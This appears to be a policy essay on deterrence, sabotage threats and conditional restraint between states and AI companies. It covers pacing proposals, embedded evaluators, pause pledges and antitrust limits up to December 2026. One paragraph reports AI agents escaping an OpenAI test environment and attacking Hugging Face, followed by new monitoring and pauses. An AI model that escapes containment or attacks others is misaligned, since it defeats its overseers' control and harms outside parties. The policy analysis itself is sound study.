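Deterrence works only if a state must cross some line to reach the forbidden result and its rival can see when it does. In MIRI's view, automated AI research meets neither condition. Companies automate research a little at a time, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. A model trained to write software may also turn out to be good at AI research, and its developers can improve it after training in unforeseen ways. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast such progress with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable.

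MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But without inspections, a state may not know whether its rival has crossed the line, so it can't make the threat precise enough to get the rival to accept them. It could threaten targets unrelated to the suspected project, but other governments would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

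Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Courts also enforce vague standards, such as laws that require people to act "reasonably". Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it through talks.

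The comparison with the power grid is of limited use because a government can easily avoid the hostile act of bringing down a grid, whereas AI research is ordinary business and each step towards automating it may be profitable. A vague threat would either leave companies free to continue or frighten governments into stopping work that their rivals would have tolerated.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to see and leave more time to act. But states would also give up some harmless uses of AI, which lowers C and makes restraint less attractive.

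### Whether the target would hit back

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a rival may be too frightened of retaliation to carry out its threat. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to some cyberattacks. A Chinese government considering sabotage would have to weigh that risk, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. The government might prefer to accept the risks of an American superintelligence.

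Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics who discuss retaliation are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is finished, so it doesn't depend on retaliation afterwards or on the target knowing who was responsible. This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM needs reliable retaliation, but the saboteur may still be deterred, since a secret attack can go wrong and reveal who carried it out.

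The United States has not said clearly how it would respond to attacks on American AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes this as a significant gap and recommends credible commitments to specific responses, such as sanctions. A firmer position would make attacks less likely, but it would also weaken the threat that MAIM relies on. A government that promises severe punishment for any attack on its AI projects can't expect its rivals to be reassured by their own threats of sabotage.

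### Three ways to avert an attack

In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways a target can avert an attack on its AI project into three groups, which resemble the traditional categories of deterrence.

| Approach | How it discourages an attack | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Defences, concealment and spare capacity make the attack unlikely to succeed | The owner pays in advance, and the attacker can choose any weak point that remains |
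| Punishment | The attacker expects to lose more from retaliation than it gains | The victim may not know who attacked, or may not dare to respond to a small attack |
| Reassurance | Peace offers the rival enough, and the project frightens it little enough, that it prefers not to attack | Reputations change slowly, and the leader can later withdraw what it offered |

Denial works best when attacks are expensive. A cyberattack may cost so little that even a small chance of success makes it worth trying. The threat of retaliation in kind also does little to deter a state that is losing the race, because it would sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a stronger one.

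Mueller also warns against assuming that China wants to attack. Its leaders might let the United States develop AGI first, expecting to put it to better use. They would then want to spy on American projects, and sabotage would be counterproductive.

The three approaches can interfere with one another. A state can't protect its AI projects as well as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology to seem less threatening may help the rival attack. Mueller prefers measures that avoid these conflicts, such as spare capacity, better ways to identify attackers, and fewer boasts about the military power AGI will bring.

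Later RAND work considers resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry better able to withstand an attack, drawing on the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threatening preventive war.

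This contradicts the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* to avoid hardening. Which advice is safer depends largely on whether the protected state is racing. If it is, *Against racing to AGI* warns that hardening may leave its rival with only the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. If it is holding back, resilience limits the harm it would suffer from an unjustified attack. This raises S, so the state can keep holding back with less confidence in its rival.

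### The promise inside the threat

MAIM works only if a side that holds back can expect its rival to leave it alone. Schelling and Myerson found that every effective threat needs this assurance, so MAIM cannot fully replace trust.

If an attack leaves B with R when it races and S when it holds back, the earlier arithmetic for Myerson's formula applies. A 60% chance of being attacked for racing no longer deters B once it sees more than a 33% chance that A will attack even if it holds back. A could restore deterrence by becoming more likely to attack if B races or less likely to attack if B holds back, but only the second makes holding back safer.

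A state that complies still has reasons to fear attack. Its rival might misread harmless activity, as the United States misread Iraq's, or a new government might come to power. Mueller adds that a state that already had AGI might attack others to preserve its advantage. Under MAIM, a state that held back would have left its facilities exposed, making such an attack easier.

Nuclear weapons give a state some protection, since an attacker would fear retaliation. For lesser attacks, the two sides could agree that inspectors must investigate a suspected breach before either side does damage, and that the accused can stop the disputed work during the inspection. This wouldn't stop a government determined to attack, but it would reduce the danger from honest mistakes.

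Milder pressure can also help a state learn whether its rival is sincere. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that contains a rising rival in limited ways short of war. Containment reduces what a hostile rival can gain by pretending to cooperate, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this evidence is enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war even when it expects a large shift in power.

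When one side is 30% confident that the other is sincere, Kydd's trial round needs at least 1.35 times the stakes of the main round to expose an exploiter. If containment halves what the exploiter can gain in the main round, 0.67 times is enough. Limits on chip exports could serve as containment for AI, but only if the leader would relax them in return for verified restraint, because limits that stay in place whatever the rival does give it no reason to hold back.

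### Agreement or concealment

In the example of the secret weapon, B would be better off if it couldn't hide whether it was building. When A has only a 20% chance of finding proof, A attacks so often that B loses 15 on average, whether it builds or not. If B lets A see enough to raise that chance above 50%, B stops building, A stops attacking, and B loses nothing. B should therefore accept inspections if they harm it by less than 15, counting any military secrets they expose. Here the threat of attack supports a conditional agreement, because B can escape the threat by letting A see more.

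If inspections would lower B's payoff by more than 15, B will refuse them and accept the risk of attack. It will also hide its work if it thinks that A will attack anyway, or that A can attack only what A can see. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which international inspectors had been visiting. Iraq then built a much larger secret programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War ten years later. The bombing clearly didn't make the programme easier to monitor, and historians disagree about whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam more determined to get one.

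If a government can't hide its very large AI training runs, a threat of sabotage or attack gives it reason to prove that those runs comply with an agreement. Research on algorithms is much easier to hide. If a rival threatened to attack that research, the government would probably continue it in secret, with fewer outsiders to check its safety.

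## Conditional restraint among AI companies

AI companies can't bomb each other's data centres, but unlike rival states, they are subject to a government that can enforce rules on all of them. If Congress limited AI development, a company that broke the limit could face fines or a ban, and its rivals wouldn't have to retaliate. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a limit. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that federal legislation had largely stalled, although Democrats, whose leaders had called for a bill, were about to take control of both chambers. In the meantime, a company deciding whether to hold back had to rely on its rivals' promises, much as a state does.

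### How companies differ from states

The same government restricts what companies may promise each other, because competition law forbids many agreements between competitors. Companies also depend on employees, who can choose where to work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when new employees chose Anthropic for some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, restraint helps companies recruit, which reduces the temptation to race (T − C). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whatever attracted them. Employees can also leave a company that slows down and take what they know to one that doesn't.

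Investors can leave too. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. On 30 November it announced it was delaying its next model, and its shares rose 5%, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). This is weak evidence that investors accept restraint, because the price had been unstable since trading began a week earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put off a share sale in 2026. He said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

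Rivals can learn something about a company's progress by paying to use its released models and testing them, but they can't see the models that the company uses only internally. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has said that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but rivals would know less about each company's progress.

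### One company outside the pact

Restraint is harder to sustain among several companies than between two. Suppose the race is a stag hunt in which restraint fails if even one company races. With the payoffs used earlier, a company needs to be 57% confident that all its rivals will hold back before it does the same. If it has four rivals that decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to hold back.

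One company determined to race can also draw in others that would have tolerated it alone. Suppose A holds back only if nobody races, B tolerates one racer, C tolerates two and D tolerates three. E always races. A therefore races too. Two racers are too many for B, so B joins, followed by C and then D for the same reason. All five end up racing, although B, C and D would have tolerated E alone. If A could tolerate one racer, the other four would all keep holding back. A pledge that takes effect only when everyone signs would prevent this, but E could block it by refusing to sign.

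A group that is ahead of the outsider can slow down for a while without falling behind. Amodei accepts that American companies face this limit, and Berkowitz quotes his warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if those companies slow down by more than their lead. If the group works at a fraction s of full speed and the outsider works at full speed, a lead of G months lasts G / (1 − s) months. The table uses an invented lead of eight months.

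| Speed of the companies in the pact | How long the lead lasts | Progress they make, in months of full-speed work | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a full pause) | 8 months | 0 | 8 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 8 | 8 months |
| 80% | 40 months | 32 | 8 months |

The leaders keep their lead for longer if they slow down than if they stop, but the total delay is the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. An eight-month lead isn't enough for that unless the outsider slows down too. The leaders may be able to delay somewhat longer than eight months, because an outsider that copies them will have less to copy when they slow down.

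### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Only the company that is behind has to stop, which could remove the pressure to cut corners near the end of a close race. But OpenAI decides whether the rival is careful enough and close enough. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, and OpenAI kept competing. It could do so without breaking its promise because it had never accepted that Anthropic met the conditions.

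The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, states that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed and judge that weaker safeguards won't add meaningfully to the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer. Without these limits, one careless release could lead every company to lower its safeguards to the same level.

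Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to stop training if its models reached a dangerous threshold and it could not be certain they were safe, even if a rival was ahead. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay development if it thinks it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to Attack of the Fanboy. In a passage of the policy quoted by Futurism, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

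Anthropic's old pledge gave rivals no reason to hold back, because Anthropic would have stopped regardless of what they did. The new pledge is closer to conditional restraint. If rivals slow down, Anthropic's lead grows and it has to delay when the danger is high, but if they catch up, it may continue.

A promise of this kind works badly when both companies make it. The follower has no lead, so its policy never requires it to stop. It keeps going until it catches up, and then the leader is free to continue too. The two companies then race when they are closest together, which is when they have the most reason to neglect safety in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

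Rivals also can't easily check whether the condition is met. They can see what a company releases, but a lead depends on what each company has in its laboratories, and Anthropic itself judges whether it leads. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". That seems slightly too strong, since a company that publicly claims to lead while ignoring a serious danger would embarrass itself, though it can avoid this by saying that the race is close.

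| Commitment | Effect of rivals' actions | Who decides whether the condition is met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Restraint starts when a careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Safeguards may weaken after a rival's careless release | OpenAI, after a public event |
| Anthropic's original pause pledge | A rival's lead does not cancel it | Anthropic |
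| Anthropic's policy from February 2026 | Restraint ends when Anthropic has no lead | Anthropic |
| Common limits on pace, proposed by Amodei in September 2026 | Restraint starts when other companies join | Not settled |

### Who moved first in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary but did not ask any company to do so yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

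Signing required little sacrifice, and even a company that intended to race could have let its staff sign. The statement was more useful as evidence of what people inside rival companies believe. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. When people from rival companies sign the same statement, it is harder for each company to doubt that the others see the danger.

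That same month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training. It also introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic, which had incidents of its own, said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Neither company waited for the other, but each had a strong interest in preventing its own agents from attacking people, so these measures are little evidence of whether either would give up an advantage for mutual restraint.

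Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, without halting progress, and divided his plan into three steps:

- Each company admits "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside it with access like that of employees.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
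- The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Two and a half hours after the essay appeared, Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan's general direction. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

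By admitting outside evaluators first, Anthropic avoided a situation in which each company waits for the other, and OpenAI matched it the same day. But this step required the least restraint, because a company can admit evaluators and continue at full speed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that companies were promoting evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down. The exchange still matters for later agreements, because companies will be reluctant to accept a limit unless someone can check that their rivals are keeping to it. Each company said it favoured pacing AI development, but then waited for rivals or the government to act.

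Amodei proposed several levels of agreement with rival states. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. The next is testing models before release, perhaps through an international standards body. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He compared the speed limit to Cold War limits on missiles. The highest level is a full pause.

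Starting with a narrow ban lets governments risk little while they learn whether the other side complies, but the more useful restrictions are also harder to verify. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express objects to comparing AI with missiles, because satellites could count missiles but nobody can measure an AI's rate of self-improvement from outside.

Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips, which could make agreement harder. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when one side has a large lead, the leader can end up pausing while the follower races. A policy that widens the American lead may therefore weaken China's reason to join, unless the United States offers to relax the restrictions in return. The early reaction was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called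 the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI later that month, but it included no limit on development.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor its models
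- an internal team that confirms the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

The accord included Meta and xAI, which might have undone a narrower pact from outside. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although their leaders or founders attended the meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

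However, the accord does not require any company to slow down, and no company's duties depend on what the others do. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's statement that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology safely". Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may be the accord's most useful provision for later restraint.

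### What the companies had done by December

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI published new proposals within hours of each other. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities and said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked other developers to promise the same. OpenAI had begun a pause in training and testing its most capable models in September, and it also pointed to the competitive disadvantage this created.

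| Step | Position in early December 2026 | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Six people at work since October | The evaluators' published findings, with some redactions |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Pledged in September | Little, beyond what OpenAI and its evaluators choose to publish |
| OpenAI's pause | Began in September | Mainly OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic's delay | In force until January | Mainly Anthropic's own account, unless evaluators confirm it |
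| White House accord | Signed | Who signed it, but not yet whether each company complies |
| A common limit on pace | Proposed only | Nothing to check |

Both companies kept releasing advanced models during this period. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. These releases are consistent with pacing, which allows progress to continue, but they make restraint hard to see from outside. Companies usually release a model months after they begin training it, so customers might not notice a six-week delay.

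The evaluators at Anthropic come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They have company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few defined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of Anthropic's models are off limits. Other evaluators have less access and independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews only a narrow part of Anthropic's work and needs approval to publish.

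These terms were hard to negotiate. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off therefore affects companies as well as armies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. An evaluator working inside both companies would be ideal for mutual restraint because it could tell each whether the other was complying, but each company would also have the strongest reason to keep secrets from it.

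Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says they will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and compares them unfavourably with the large teams of examiners inside banks. Simple arithmetic supports part of his concern. If a company carries out 200 training runs a year and evaluators can examine 20 chosen at random, they have a 10% chance of finding a single forbidden run, well below the 32% needed to deter cheating with the example payoffs. If cheating takes five runs, the chance of finding at least one rises to 41%, which would be enough if they found the breach in time. A small team is therefore more likely to deter cheating that requires several runs.

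On 3 December, thezvi wrote that the promise of employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality", although he thought the companies were doing some good by letting evaluators in. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which weakens the evidence for a rival that suspects they chose friendly ones.

Amodei's November proposal included a more direct limit on speed. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version. The table shows how many generations the company could produce in a year if each model could build its successor without help from older ones.

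| Time a model needs to build its successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

The wait matters more as AI research becomes faster, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor. A fourteen-day wait would make little difference to a company that needs three months per model. Companies could keep using older models during the wait, so the effect would be smaller than in the table. A rival would also need someone inside the company to confirm that the new model was idle.

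OpenAI wants companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed thresholds. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better. Pachocki concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore stay above a perplexity limit while its models became much better at solving problems. OpenAI has published its own figures, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

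### Why competition law gets in the way

An agreement between American companies to slow down together may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as a restriction on output.

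A pacing agreement among AI companies might violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Under the rule of reason, companies can argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous. The main case for pacing is close to that second argument.

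An agreement's legal risk also depends on its wording. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it includes no mutual restraint.

Under antitrust law, a company may slow down on its own, and if its rival then does the same, a court won't infer an agreement from their similar behaviour alone. But a company that privately tells its rival "we will slow down if you do" is inviting an agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over such invitations even when the competitor declined. Unconditional promises are therefore legally safer, but they give rivals less reason to follow.

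Existing antitrust exemptions cover only part of the problem. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. If the companies notify the government, it also limits their liability to actual rather than triple damages. This could help companies test models together or share safety research. But the Act doesn't protect an agreement that restricts its members' other research, unless they need the restriction to protect secrets, so it gives little protection to a promise to hold back.

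Government involvement could help in several ways:

- The Justice Department can say in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an agreement, but private parties could still sue.
- Congress could exempt agreements that meet set conditions, perhaps with officials supervising the talks so that companies don't also discuss prices.
- Congress could impose the limit itself, in which case the companies would need no agreement.

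The last option would also bind domestic companies that refused to join a pact. American law generally protects competitors who lobby together for legislation, so the companies can jointly ask for such a limit even if they can't agree to one among themselves.

Amodei's essay mentions government mediation and antitrust waivers. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. His claim holds for embedded evaluators, which don't require competitors to coordinate, according to Holland & Knight, and for pauses that a company chooses alone. It is weaker for agreements between rivals on how fast they will develop AI.

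### Does pacing protect the companies in front?

Such agreements are suspect under competition law because companies that slow down together may do so for their own benefit. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know this was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answered by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

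Karpf accepts that Amodei's worries may be sincere, and he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone goes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and beating OpenAI commercially when Amodei wrote his essay, so a slower race would have suited Anthropic.

How far this is true depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a leader is eight months ahead. If both companies have to work at half speed, the follower needs 16 months instead of eight to reach the leader's starting position, and the leader stays ahead. If both have to stop at the same level of capability, the follower catches up. OpenAI's thresholds resemble this second kind of limit, although a leader with a large safety team might meet the requirements first and continue. Expensive audits would also burden small companies more, unless the rules applied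 only to the most advanced models.

Amodei has replied that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His legislative plan also fits poorly with the idea that he mainly wants protection. He would let states pass stricter safety laws than the federal government, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm by showing that they followed the rules. An established company seeking protection would normally want one federal standard and immunity for meeting it.

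These replies weaken the charge about Amodei's motives but don't answer Karpf's question about who should be in control. A public body could set the thresholds and choose the evaluators, which would give the leading companies less power over the pace. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pause partly meet Sacks's challenge, because both companies acted before any law required them to. But a company with a lead of several months could delay for six weeks and still be ahead.
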